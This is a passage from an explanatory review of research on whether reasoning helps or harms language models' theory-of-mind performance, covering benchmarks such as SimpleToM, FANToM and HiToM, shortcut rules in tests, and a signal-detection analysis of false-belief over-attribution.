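Reasoning could help more when identifying the belief is only the first step. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The questions are whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and whether it was reasonable of her to pay. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

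GPT-4o answered 95.6% of the awareness questions correctly, but only 49.5% of the behaviour questions and 15.3% of the questions about whether the behaviour was reasonable. The last figure is so far below chance that the model must have been making a systematic error, presumably judging Mary by what the reader knows.

The researchers tried two main remedies: telling the model to think step by step, and reminding it of its own answer about what the character knew.

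| Model and question | No help | Step by step | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, behaviour | 49.5% | 62.8% | 82.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, behaviour | 58.2% | 57.2% | 89.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behaviour | 67.0% | 77.2% | 96.9% |
| GPT-4o, judgement | 15.3% | 39.2% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, judgement | 10.0% | 35.2% | 25.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judgement | 24.9% | 39.4% | 84.1% |

Chain of thought helped in five of the six cases, though no model reached 40% on judgement. The reminder worked much better for behaviour. It provides a step that is nearly always correct and signals that the step matters, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state made little difference.

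In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o's step-by-step answer predicted that the neighbour, "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake inside, would keep away and call animal control. The story doesn't support that mental state, and the mistake seems to have come from leaving out the step of working out what the neighbour could see. A shorter trace would not have supplied that step, and GPT-4o made the same mistake when it answered directly.

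Reasoning models narrowed the gap but did not close it. R1 scored 73.8% on behaviour and 65.8% on judgement, and o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, scored 84.1% and 59.5%. GPT-5, which Gu and colleagues added in a later version of the paper, scored lower, at 64.4% and 40.0%. Its behaviour score matched that of Claude 3 Opus, a non-reasoning model from early 2024.

Newer research suggests that the gap between knowing and using persists. *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act in an environment, scores "functional" theory of mind, shown in an agent's actions, separately from "literal" theory of mind, shown in its answers. On the hard tasks, the model listed as Gemini-Pro averaged 6.7% on the functional measure and 63.3% on the literal one. But on the standard tasks, it did better on the functional measure (39.2% against 27.5%). The gap therefore depends heavily on the task,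 and the hard tasks may also be difficult for reasons unrelated to beliefs.

Some reasoning models are very good at using an understanding of beliefs to decide how to act. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), players had to plan and take actions that would give someone else a false belief. GPT-5's success rate was about 25 percentage points higher than that of human participants, while Claude Opus 4.1's was about 18 points lower. The large gap between these two models makes it hard to attribute GPT-5's success to reasoning alone.

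### Tracking who heard what

FANToM's conversations require a different kind of multi-step inference, because people leave and return while the others keep talking. Kim and colleagues tested chain of thought on them in 2023. Their strictest comparison with humans required correct answers to several types of question about the same piece of information. Adding "let's think step by step" raised the score of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 from 12.3% to 26.6%, compared with 87.5% for humans.

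The improvement was uneven. GPT-4's score on the combined questions about who had access to a given fact rose from 29.0% to 57.7%. Its score on belief questions rose from 73.3% to 80.6% when they were multiple-choice, but only from 65.3% to 66.7% when they were free-response.

Chain of thought also changed which mistakes models made. When asked to list everyone who knew something, models less often included people who had missed it, but most models more often left out people who had heard it. Kim and colleagues concluded that chain of thought selectively helps models identify who is unaware. Part of the gain could therefore come from models answering more readily that someone doesn't know, which helps only when that is true.

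Some later reasoning models did better. De Haan and colleagues reprint scores from a 2025 paper by some of the researchers who created FANToM, in which GPT-4o answered 11.1% of complete question sets correctly, R1 37.9% and o1-preview 44.4%. They argue that reasoning helps so much here because one inconsistent answer makes the whole set count as wrong. But o3-mini never got above 1.9%, and QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, scored zero.

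Consistency was still a problem in October 2026. *ABACUS* (2026) tested Kimi K3, a recent Chinese model, at maximum reasoning effort on matched FANToM questions. The model got all six answers right in 35% of sets. This measure differs from the original one, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Every response finished normally within the 131,072-token limit, so cut-off responses can't explain the failures.

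### Predicting an opponent

Questions about a story only require a model to describe what someone thinks. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, studied a game in which the model has to act on its expectations of another player. The model plays an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk in each of 150 rounds, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer is a computer program that learns from the employee's choices and accounts for what the employee is likely to expect.

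The researchers compared an ordinary prompt with "social chain of thought", which asks the model to predict the employer's move before choosing its own. The table gives the mean payoff per round in cents.

| Player | Ordinary prompt | Prediction first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested |

Every model given the new prompt earned much more. GPT-4.1 earned about as much as the human participants, who earned around 27, and slightly more than GPT-5, which reasons without a special prompt. Since one short prediction was enough, the result is evidence for adding a relevant step but little evidence about long reasoning.

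The predictions were often poor. GPT-4.1 did better than chance, DeepSeek no better than chance and Gemini worse than chance. The payoffs help explain how bad predictions could still be useful. Sohail and colleagues give the value of working as 50 − 100p, where p is the probability that the employer does not inspect. This implies that the employee earns 50 cents for working when inspected or shirking when not inspected, and nothing otherwise. A player who tossed a coin would average 25 cents whatever the employer did.

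All three models earned less than that with the ordinary prompt. GPT-4.1 chose to work in only 4.8% of rounds and DeepSeek in 1.4%, so the employer could easily learn to inspect them. Tossing a coin would have given GPT-4.1 about 70% of its improvement, and would have given Gemini more than the prediction prompt did.

Asking for a prediction seems to have helped largely by breaking a predictable habit. Gemini's choices came to resemble sophisticated social reasoning, in that the mathematical model that fitted them best has a player consider how its own moves affect the opponent's expectations. But most of Gemini's predictions were wrong, probably because the employer was also adapting to Gemini.

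A mental-state step can therefore be useful without being correct, but only under certain conditions. In this game, predictable players do worse, so almost anything that varies a model's choices will help. Varying answers doesn't help with a question about where Sally thinks the marble is, and attributing the wrong belief to her will usually produce a wrong answer. Accuracy matters in the game too, since GPT-4.1 could not have averaged more than 25 cents without some successful predictions.

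The prompt did not help everywhere. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, it left DeepSeek's overall payoff about the same, but the model's results declined less as its opponents became more sophisticated, so it probably did worse against the simplest ones. GPT-5 earned more than humans against every type of opponent, and it earned the most against the most sophisticated.

### More reasoning effort

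None of this evidence directly contradicts the strongest claims of harm, which are about models reasoning for too long, because most of it compares some reasoning with little or none. The few results that vary how much a model reasons are more relevant to the disagreement.

Raising o1's reasoning effort to high barely changed its SimpleToM scores, which rose from 58.8% to 60.2% on behaviour and from 32.5% to 33.3% on judgement. In the FANToM scores that de Haan and colleagues reprint, o1 improved from 28.3% at low effort to 37.9% at high. By contrast, o3 declined on HiToM, though this may be due to the output limit.

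Extra reasoning neither helped nor harmed GPT-5 on a simpler task in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Models had to estimate how likely a character was to look in each of several containers. People tend to let their own knowledge of the true location affect such estimates, a bias called the curse of knowledge. At low, medium and high reasoning effort, GPT-5 assigned nearly 100% to the container that matched the character's belief. GPT-4o assigned it only 43% in one condition and about 77% in others. GPT-5 had no room to improve, but extra reasoning could have made its estimates worse and didn't.

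On harder questions, the kind of reasoning also affects scores. Across all 1,800 questions in the test by You and colleagues, the four late-2026 models scored between 45.6% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) and 59.4% (GPT-6 Sol) with a chain-of-thought prompt. With HopTrace, the researchers' own method, the same four scored between 70.4% and 72.9%.

### What the view concedes

De Haan and colleagues concede that they cannot say how large the benefit of reasoning is, or rule out that models recognised some of the tests. They also accept that a trace may not show the real reason for an answer. That last limitation equally weakens their examples of good reasoning and the other side's examples of bad reasoning.

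The evidence also comes mainly from tasks in which someone lacks information. Every main character in SimpleToM is unaware of the key fact, so a model that always assumed ignorance would answer every awareness question correctly. The Sally-Anne stories and the GPT-5 test likewise ask about false beliefs. These tests can show that reasoning helps a model notice what a character has missed, but not whether it also makes the model underestimate what characters know.

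FANToM includes people who know the relevant facts, and chain of thought made most models more likely to leave these people off their lists. The scores that de Haan and colleagues reprint show a similar problem, with most of the reasoning models scoring lower than GPT-4o on true-belief questions from a reworded version of ToMi.

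## The case that current tests do not settle the matter

Both views so far depend on test scores. Other researchers doubt that the scores reveal much about this ability, because a model can answer many of the questions without reasoning about minds at all. If they are right, a score that rises or falls as a model reasons longer might have little to do with how well it infers beliefs.

### High scores with almost no reasoning

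The most direct evidence comes from *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained five small Qwen2.5 models on 3,200 belief questions. The models had between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and one of them, 7B-1M, accepts very long inputs. Most of the questions were HiToM-style, of orders 0 to 3. The rest came from ExploreToM, a set of stories built with a search program to be hard for models. The researchers kept all the fourth-order questions for testing.

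The researchers trained each model in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the correct answer, with no reasoning to imitate. In reinforcement learning, it wrote out reasoning and an answer, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was right and the format correct. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on fourth-order questions and on ToMi, neither of which was in the training data.

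| Model | Fourth order: before → reinforcement / supervised | ToMi: before → reinforcement / supervised |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.8 → 85.8 / 88.2 | 29.4 → 54.3 / 77.8 |
| 1.5B | 25.2 → 89.3 / 86.2 | 54.1 → 75.9 / 76.3 |
| 3B | 27.5 → 88.2 / 92.7 | 47.8 → 80.2 / 79.6 |
| 7B | 28.8 → 82.8 / 94.0 | 54.7 → 74.0 / 80.9 |
| 7B-1M | 17.8 → 94.5 / 93.7 | 54.9 → 81.1 / 81.1 |

With a step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o scored 46.2% on the fourth-order questions and DeepSeek-V3 scored 58.7%. A tiny model trained only to state answers beat both by a wide margin, and it still scored 80.3% when trained on just 800 questions. Scores for other model sizes varied more with the amount of training data. The 7B-1M model scored 86.3% with 800 training questions, 64.7% with 1,600 and 93.7% with 3,200.

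Reinforcement learning rewarded the models for writing something before answering, but those with 3 billion parameters or fewer wrote less and less as their rewards rose. The 1.5B model's responses became 88.4% shorter while its HiToM accuracy rose from 40.7% to 79.2%. Lu and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse". The 7B models kept writing long responses.

In one of their examples, five people are in a room with a tomato in a red envelope. Ella leaves first, and the others move the tomato around before leaving one by one. Benjamin later tells Ella privately that it is in a blue bathtub. The question is where Gracie thinks William thinks Benjamin thinks Ella thinks the tomato is. The answer is the red envelope, since Gracie doesn't know about the private conversation. Three models answered correctly, but their reasoning differed. The 7B-1M model went through what each person saw. The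 3B model reasoned in three sentences and dropped Benjamin from the chain of beliefs. The 0.5B model copied the words "reasoning process here" from its instructions and then gave its answer.

### Whether the larger model's reasoning was real

GPT-4.1 rated the reasoning on 600 fourth-order questions for logical coherence and accuracy about the story, on a scale from 0 to 1. After reinforcement learning, the 7B-1M model's rating rose from 0.515 to 0.717 and the 3B model's from 0.423 to 0.598, so "collapse" describes the length of the 3B model's reasoning better than its quality. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest rating, 0.826, but answered far fewer of the questions correctly than either trained model.

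Lu and colleagues also gave the written reasoning to GPT-4o-mini to see whether it would help another model. GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 30.5% to 91.8% with the 7B-1M model's reasoning, and to 76.2% with the 3B model's. The reasoning may simply have contained the answer. When the researchers removed the concluding sentence, the scores were still 77.3% and 55.8%. That doesn't fully rule this out, because the answer can also appear earlier. In the tomato example, the statement that Ella thinks the tomato is in the red envelope appears three times in the 7B-1M model's reasoning before the conclusion. The experiment shows that the reasoning contained useful information, but not that GPT-4o-mini learned a method from it.

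Better reasoning didn't guarantee better answers either. In a ToMi story, Ava leaves the room and Emily then moves a pumpkin from a basket to a bottle. The question is where Emily thinks Ava will look for it. The 7B-1M model mixed up the order of events and answered "the bottle". The 3B model correctly answered "the basket", but its reasoning included the false claim that the story never mentions the pumpkin being moved.

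### What the models may have learned instead

In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) report results that are hard to explain as learning to reason about minds. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7B model on HiToM questions of orders 1 to 3. Its accuracy then rose with difficulty, from 73.3% at order 1 to 94.2% at order 4, which was not included in the training. Before training, its accuracy fell with difficulty, from 65.8% at order 1 to 34.2% at order 4. Training another copy only on order 4 reduced its first-order score to 35.0%.

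The skill also didn't transfer. The model trained on orders 1 to 3 scored 59.9% on OpenToM, a set of longer stories, while the untrained model scored 59.2% with a step-by-step prompt. A model that learned to answer FANToM's false-belief questions with 91.5% accuracy did no better than the untrained model at listing who knew what in the same kind of conversation.

In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) looked for the patterns by asking a language model to propose simple rules for answering the questions in eight test sets. They turned each rule into a short program and measured how often it was right. They judged four of the sets prone to shortcuts: HiToM, ToMi, FANToM and ExploreToM. On HiToM, one rule correctly answered 95% of all questions and 99% of third- and fourth-order questions.

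They describe this rule as giving the object's location when "the outermost agent" leaves. If this means the character named first, the rule gives the wrong answer to the tomato question, because the tomato is in a red bucket when Gracie leaves. A rule that works there is to give the location at the first departure by any of the named characters. Suppose that everyone starts in the same room, leaves one at a time and never returns. The first to leave doesn't know about later moves, and everyone still in the room knows what that person saw, so a question with four layers of belief depends only on where the object was at that first departure.

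This rule is a valid inference from the test's assumptions, not an accident of the data, so "shortcut" may be too harsh a word for it. The same is true of two rules for ToMi, which are the right ways to answer reality and memory questions. One gives an object's last location if the question contains "really" or "now", and the other gives its first location if the question asks about the beginning. The FANToM rules are more worrying. If a person's name appears in the relevant part of the conversation, answering "yes" to any question about whether that person knows a fact is right 85% of the time.

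### Why this weakens both other views

The claim that long reasoning harms belief inference relies heavily on HiToM, where models often did better with short answers. If a model can answer correctly by looking up one event, a correct short answer is weak evidence that it understood the characters' beliefs and that longer reasoning then undermined that understanding. The opposing claim holds only if reasoning raises scores by improving how models track beliefs. But the 0.5B model gained 62 points at order 4 without writing any reasoning, so a higher score on such questions is not enough to show better tracking.

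However, a model may not use a shortcut even when one is available. The models in these experiments learned the patterns from hundreds or thousands of similar questions. Before training, Lu and colleagues' models scored 18% to 29% at order 4, and the much larger GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 also scored far below what the rule achieves. There is no direct evidence that R1 or o3 used the rule.

Zhong and colleagues also found that reasoning helps when the shortcuts are absent. They trained a 7B model on OpenToM, where they had found no simple rule that worked. The model scored 89.1% after reinforcement learning with written reasoning, 83.1% after supervised fine-tuning, and 78.7% after reinforcement learning without reasoning. On ExploreToM the order was reversed, though all three scores were between 94.3% and 96.1%. They argue that this explains why Lu and colleagues found so little benefit from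 reasoning.

Their result supports choosing better tests more than it supports giving up on tests, but it has two gaps. The supervised model learned only from answers, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would do after learning from good examples of reasoning. Zhong and colleagues also found no shortcut-free questions above second order, where the largest harms have been reported. On ToMATO, which passed their check, reinforcement learning scored 3.1 points higher with written reasoning than without it, whereas Gong and colleagues found that reasoning models did slightly worse there. Both results could be right, because one study compares ways of training a small model and the other compares finished models.

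### Deciding how deeply to think about a mind

Wagner and colleagues' two-step scheme leads to a different complaint, which would apply even to a test without shortcuts. The full argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Thinking about other minds is costly, and people don't always do it. In cooperative tasks, people can often rely on shared norms. In competition, it pays to think about what an opponent expects.
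2. A reasoner therefore has to choose whether to consider minds at all, and how deeply, before inferring anything.
3. A wrong answer can come from choosing the wrong depth or from reasoning badly at the right one.
4. In existing tests, the question reveals the depth. "Where does Anne think that Sally thinks the marble is?" tells the model to consider two nested beliefs.
5. So these tests measure the inference and leave out the choice, which is an essential part of theory of mind.

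To support the fourth step, Wagner and colleagues asked models to name the theory-of-mind order of each of 100 HiToM questions. GPT-4o was right 92% of the time when it answered directly and 100% of the time when it reasoned first. Showing it the story made no difference. On FANToM, it scored 86% when answering directly and 92% when reasoning first. Naming the order was much easier than answering the questions, so Wagner and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in the inference.

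Overthinking could be an error in choosing how deeply to reason about a speaker's mind. A model might treat a harmless remark as strategic, work out what the speaker wants the listener to believe, and reach a conclusion that would make sense only if the speaker were scheming. Wagner and colleagues note that deep mentalizing in a cooperative situation can produce false beliefs about harm. GPT-4 seems to have made this kind of mistake when it theorized that Benjamin had a "real plan" when he failed to mention a cat. The mistake was looking for a plan at all, so better logic wouldn't have helped.

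The fifth step seems too strong. A model that correctly labels a question as first-order may still reason about what Anne wants Sally to think. Existing tests can therefore catch a model reasoning about more levels of belief than the question requires, but a score alone doesn't distinguish this from an ordinary logical error. The tests are worse at detecting a model that never reasons about anyone's mental state unless prompted, which may be a more common failure in conversation.

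Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, had models play simple games with very simple partners. They found that a model could predict its partner well and still play badly, or play well despite predicting its partner badly.

### Matched questions about minds and the world

Even when a question requires following a story closely, a model might answer wrongly because it lost track of the story rather than because it failed to reason about the belief. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) uses a story generator called StorySim to separate the two. Its characters walk between rooms, and anyone in a room sees where the others go when they leave. A typical question about minds is "Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?" The matched question about the world is "When Bob and Charlie were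 in the same room as Alice, where did Alice go?" A third version replaces the people with objects that are moved around. All three versions have the same correct answer.

In 2026 the researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Flash and several Qwen 3.5 models on 100 stories of 100 events each. Every model did far worse on the questions about minds than on the questions about the world. The much newer GPT-5.4 scored only 9 percentage points higher than GPT-4 on the questions about minds. For the GPT and Qwen models, it made little difference whether the questions about the world involved people or objects.

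This suggests that belief questions have a difficulty of their own, but the matching is imperfect. The question about the world identifies the event to look for, whereas the model has to work out for itself that this event matters to the question about minds. A model could be good at thinking about beliefs and still struggle to find the right meeting among 100 events. A model also doesn't strictly need to answer the question about the world correctly to get the matching question about minds right. GPT-5.4 got 19 questions about the world wrong, but answered the matching question about minds correctly in 10 of those cases.

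StorySim also shows how much a familiar story can inflate a score. GPT-4 and R1 both scored 100% on the standard Sally-Anne story, but 75% and 87% on random stories of the same length. Twelve students averaged 96% on a set of StorySim's belief questions.

Some of the failures showed long reasoning but no sign of invented mental states. On the harder stories, R1 often ran out of space before it answered. In one trace, it listed who entered which room, wrongly suspected a typo in the story, and went back to check. The model o3-mini had the best average across four kinds of task but came last on the second-order task, often naming the first place the characters had met. On a benchmark, all of these would count as failures of theory of mind.

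### Right and wrong for the wrong reasons

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, think that much of the disagreement arises because researchers are unclear about what they are testing. A researcher might want to know whether a model gives the same answers as people, or whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation. Hu, Sosa and Ullman compare this to multiplication, where a table of stored products can give correct answers without multiplying anything. Positive and negative results about theory of mind can both be correct, because most positive results concern matching answers, while most negative ones use altered stories to argue that the computation is different.

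A model can be right for the wrong reasons if its developer has trained it on published examples of its failures, or if general knowledge happens to give the answer. If Anne left her fork in the kitchen and Sally moved it to the bedroom, a model might say that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually kept there.

A model can also be wrong for reasons that have little to do with minds. If it fails a story about a transparent bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", it may have missed that people can see the popcorn through the bag. People also do worse on such altered stories, though not as badly as models.

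Their most relevant concern here is how readers interpret text. People expect a writer to mention things for a reason. If readers of the popcorn story are told that Sam cannot smell or taste what is in the bag, they may take this as a hint that she will rely on the label. Someone watching the scene would get no such hint. In another test item, a hard drive is "confusingly" labelled, which suggests that somebody will be confused, although the correct answer is that nobody is.

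This makes it harder to decide when a mental state is unsupported. A model that attributes a false belief to Sam goes beyond the literal text, but it may be following a normal rule of conversation. The remark about Adu's ignorance in de Haan and colleagues' flower stories may have misled models in the same way. Hu and colleagues recommend adding control questions for such side issues and comparing models' answers with people's. Without these, a wrong answer could result from either bad reasoning or a badly written question.

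### Why changes in reasoning still matter

Defenders of the experiments on reasoning length can fairly reply that when Gong and colleagues raised o3's reasoning effort, its HiToM score fell although the questions, and any shortcuts in them, stayed the same. Unless the output limit caused the fall, the model's behaviour really changed, whatever HiToM measures. Someone relying on o3 to answer these questions would have been better off with less reasoning. The same argument applies to the benefits that other researchers found when they switched Claude's thinking on.

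Doubts about the tests affect how to interpret the fall in o3's HiToM score and where else to expect a similar fall. At low effort, o3 may have found the one event that settled the answer, while at high effort it tried to follow every layer of belief and got lost. In that case, the harm might disappear in stories where no single event is enough. If extra reasoning instead made o3 invent motives, the harm should also appear in ordinary conversations about people. The fall in the score is compatible with both explanations. Extended thinking helped newer models on You and colleagues' stories, which no single event settles, and this fits the first explanation. But those were different models, and nobody has yet varied o3's effort on stories like these.

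## Whether reasoning leads models to see false beliefs that are not there

Researchers can count false-belief over-attribution, one kind of invented mental state, from a model's answers without reading its reasoning traces. A rough measure is the share of true-belief questions the model gets wrong, although this also includes errors in tracking who was in the room.

### Why a false-belief score can mislead

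A program that ignored what the characters saw and always gave the object's original location would score 100% on simple false-belief questions and 0% on the matching true-belief questions. A test with only false-belief questions cannot distinguish this program from a perfect reasoner.

BigToM's scoring guards against models that see false beliefs where there are none. In its barista story, a coworker swaps Noor's oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. Gandhi and colleagues credit a model with the false-belief answer only if it also gets the true-belief version right. They were mainly worried about a model that fails to notice the swap, since it would say "oat milk" both times and be right once by accident. But the rule catches any model that says "oat milk" regardless of what Noor saw, including one that assumes she has a false belief.

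The rule makes a large difference on BigToM's hardest questions, which describe what a character does and ask what that character must believe. When the story also stated the character's initial belief, GPT-4 (the March 2023 version) answered 62% of the true-belief questions and 77% of the false-belief questions correctly, but it got both right in only 40% of pairs, close to the 39% minimum possible with those two scores. In about 59% of pairs, it answered exactly one of the two questions correctly. Each question has two options, so in those pairs it must have chosen the same belief for the character in both versions.

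### More effort in o3-mini

The clearest figures on over-attribution in reasoning models come from Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*. This is the paper whose scores de Haan and colleagues reprinted. It tests models from 2024 and early 2025 on several test sets, one of which is Paraphrased ToMi, a reworded version of ToMi that describes actions less directly. On that set, the results for OpenAI's o3-mini at its three effort settings were:

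| Reasoning effort | False-belief accuracy | True-belief accuracy | Average | Over-attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% | 34.5% |
| Medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% | 61.5% |
| High | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% | 71.5% |

The last column is 100% minus the true-belief accuracy. From low to high effort, over-attribution doubled, while the false-belief score became almost perfect. These changes offset each other in the average, so effort appears to make no difference there, while the false-belief score alone would make effort seem enormously helpful.

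BigToM's rule would have exposed the problem. If these questions had come in matched pairs, o3-mini would have got both right in between 28% and 62.5% of pairs at low effort, but in at most 28.5% at high effort.

### Separating sensitivity from bias

As effort rose, the model might have become better at telling the two kinds of story apart, or more inclined to attribute a false belief to the character whatever the story. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgements, can separate these two changes. It assumes that each story gives the model some amount of evidence that the character is mistaken, and that the model attributes a false belief when this evidence passes a threshold.

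Let H be the share of false-belief questions that the model answers with a false belief (its hits), and F the share of true-belief questions that it also answers with one (its false alarms). H is then the false-belief accuracy and F is the over-attribution rate. The two measures are:

- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- response bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a proportion p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.975) is about 1.96. A d′ of 0 means the model's answers do not distinguish between the two kinds of story. A negative c means a bias towards false-belief answers, and a positive c means a bias towards reality. At low effort, for example, z(0.625) is 0.32 and z(0.345) is −0.40, which gives a d′ of 0.72 and a c of 0.04.

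| Reasoning effort | H | F | d′ | c | Average with the same d′ and no bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.625 | 0.345 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 64% |
| Medium | 0.905 | 0.615 | 1.02 | −0.80 | 69% |
| High | 0.995 | 0.715 | 2.01 | −1.57 | 84% |

By these measures, o3-mini was almost unbiased at low effort and strongly biased towards false beliefs at high effort, but it also became better at telling the stories apart. These two changes cancelled out in the average, which equals ½ + ½(H − F) and so depends only on the gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Both rates rose by 37 percentage points between low and high effort.

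The rises from 62.5% to 99.5% and from 34.5% to 71.5% are both 37 percentage points, but on the normal curve the first is 2.26 standard deviations and the second is only 0.97. The difference, 1.29, is the gain in d′. If only the bias had changed, a false-belief score of 99.5% would have come with a true-belief score of about 3% instead of 28.5%.

The gain in sensitivity is much less certain than the shift in bias. All the scores are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests 200 questions of each kind, so 99.5% means a single error. Two errors would make d′ 1.76, and none would make it infinite, because z(1) is infinite. A common correction, which *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies in other tasks, adds half a response to the hits and to the false alarms, and one question to each total. It lowers d′ at high effort to 1.87, but one more or one fewer correct answer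 would change that to 2.24 or 1.68. The rise from 0.72 to 1.02 between low and medium effort is only about one and a half standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

The gain in sensitivity also depends on assuming a normal curve. An alternative is to assume that the model either works out the answer or guesses. If it works out a share p of the answers and guesses "false belief" on a share g of the rest, then H = p + (1 − p)g and F = (1 − p)g, so p = H − F. On this account, o3-mini worked out 28% or 29% of the answers at every level of effort, so its sensitivity did not improve. When it guessed, it chose "false belief" 48% of the time at low effort, 87% at medium and 99% at high. The two accounts differ on whether extra reasoning made o3-mini better at telling false beliefs from true ones, but both show a large shift towards answering "false belief".

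### Chain of thought in ordinary models

Written reasoning had a similar effect on models not specially trained to reason. Kim and colleagues gave four such models the same questions with and without a prompt to reason step by step.

| Model | False-belief accuracy | True-belief accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% → 76.0% | 80.5% → 58.0% | 59.5% → 67.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.5% → 66.5% | 70.0% → 62.5% | 57.3% → 64.5% |
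| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.5% → 70.5% | 66.0% → 46.0% | 54.8% → 58.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 39.0% → 63.0% | 75.5% → 72.5% | 57.3% → 67.8% |

All four models became much better at false-belief questions and worse at true-belief questions, although Qwen missed only about six more true-belief questions, which could be due to chance. GPT-4o's over-attribution rate rose from 19.5% to 42.0%.

These results are more favourable to reasoning than o3-mini's, since every average rose. The models also had a different bias to begin with. Without reasoning, GPT-4o was biased towards reality (c was 0.58) and often gave the object's real location even when the character couldn't have known it. With a chain of thought, c fell to −0.25, a slight bias towards false beliefs, and d′ rose from 0.57 to 0.91. Some movement towards false beliefs improves a model that starts out biased towards reality, but in a model that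 is already balanced, as o3-mini was at low effort, it replaces one kind of error with another.

### Models that go the other way

The trend in o3-mini is not a general law of reasoning effort. On the same questions, o1 improved on true beliefs as its effort rose:

| Model | False-belief accuracy | True-belief accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% |
| o1, medium effort | 96.0% | 45.5% |
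| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% |
| o1-mini | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 27.5% | 90.0% |

Kim and colleagues write at one point that true-belief performance gets worse as effort increases, but their scores show this only for o3-mini. With o1, extra effort reduced the bias (c went from −1.25 to −0.95) and left sensitivity about the same. At high effort, o1 still attributed false beliefs on 51% of the true-belief questions.

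QwQ has the opposite problem. It gets nine in ten true-belief questions right but only about a quarter of false-belief questions, as expected of a model that mostly reports where the object is. QwQ and o1 both reason at length before answering, so lengthy reasoning alone does not determine which way a model errs. The developers haven't released the training data for these models, and Kim and colleagues suggest studying how reinforcement learning affects the trade-off.

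A chain of thought can also reduce over-attribution. On BigToM's more direct questions, such as whether Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk or almond milk, GPT-4 scored 91% on true beliefs when the story stated her initial belief that it was oat milk. That statement makes the errors easy to understand. With a step-by-step prompt, GPT-4's score for complete pairs rose from 90% to 98%, so its true-belief accuracy must have been at least 98%. On the harder questions about beliefs behind actions, the same prompt raised true-belief accuracy from 62% to 76% but lowered false-belief accuracy from 77% to 63%. This is the reverse of the trade-off seen in GPT-4o, and the paired score stayed at 40%.

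*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* tested models on causing beliefs instead of answering questions about them. All six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded more often when the goal was to give someone a true belief than a false one, and so did people. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success with a false belief were about a sixth of the odds with a true one. This is weak evidence about over-attribution, because creating a false belief means controlling what someone sees, which is more work. But it does show that newer models are not weaker on true beliefs in every task that involves other minds.

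### How much the models wrote

If reasoning leads a model to see false beliefs that are not there, its wrong answers might be longer than its right ones. Kim and colleagues found this pattern on Paraphrased ToMi in every reasoning model they examined. All of these models also wrote significantly more on questions about beliefs than on questions about facts, where their scores were near perfect.

About 143 of o3-mini's 144 wrong answers at high effort must have been to true-belief questions, so its long wrong answers were almost all cases of over-attribution. This link between length and over-attribution is unusually direct, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning caused the errors, because confusing stories could explain both, as with R1 on HiToM.

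Kim and colleagues also counted how often R1 switched from one line of thought to another in its traces. On Paraphrased ToMi, wrong answers averaged 9.69 thoughts and correct ones 6.21. The difference nearly disappeared on MMToM-QA, a set of questions about what someone searching a home believes and wants, with averages of 6.83 and 6.45. Wrong answers there were about as long as correct ones, or shorter. Extra reasoning effort also raised o3-mini's accuracy on that set's belief questions from 71.6% to 97.1%. Length is therefore a poor sign of error in general, though it is informative on Paraphrased ToMi.

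### Whether the answer keys are right

Over-attribution is an error only if the character knows the truth, and some test questions leave this open. Stories in the original ToMi often don't make clear where an object is. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023), which introduced the paraphrased version, explains that people then rely on common sense about physical objects and, depending on the noun in the story, give answers that disagree with ToMi's key. The paraphrased version removes such ambiguities and corrects some mislabelled second-order questions, so its key should be better, though its less direct wording may make it harder to see who was present.

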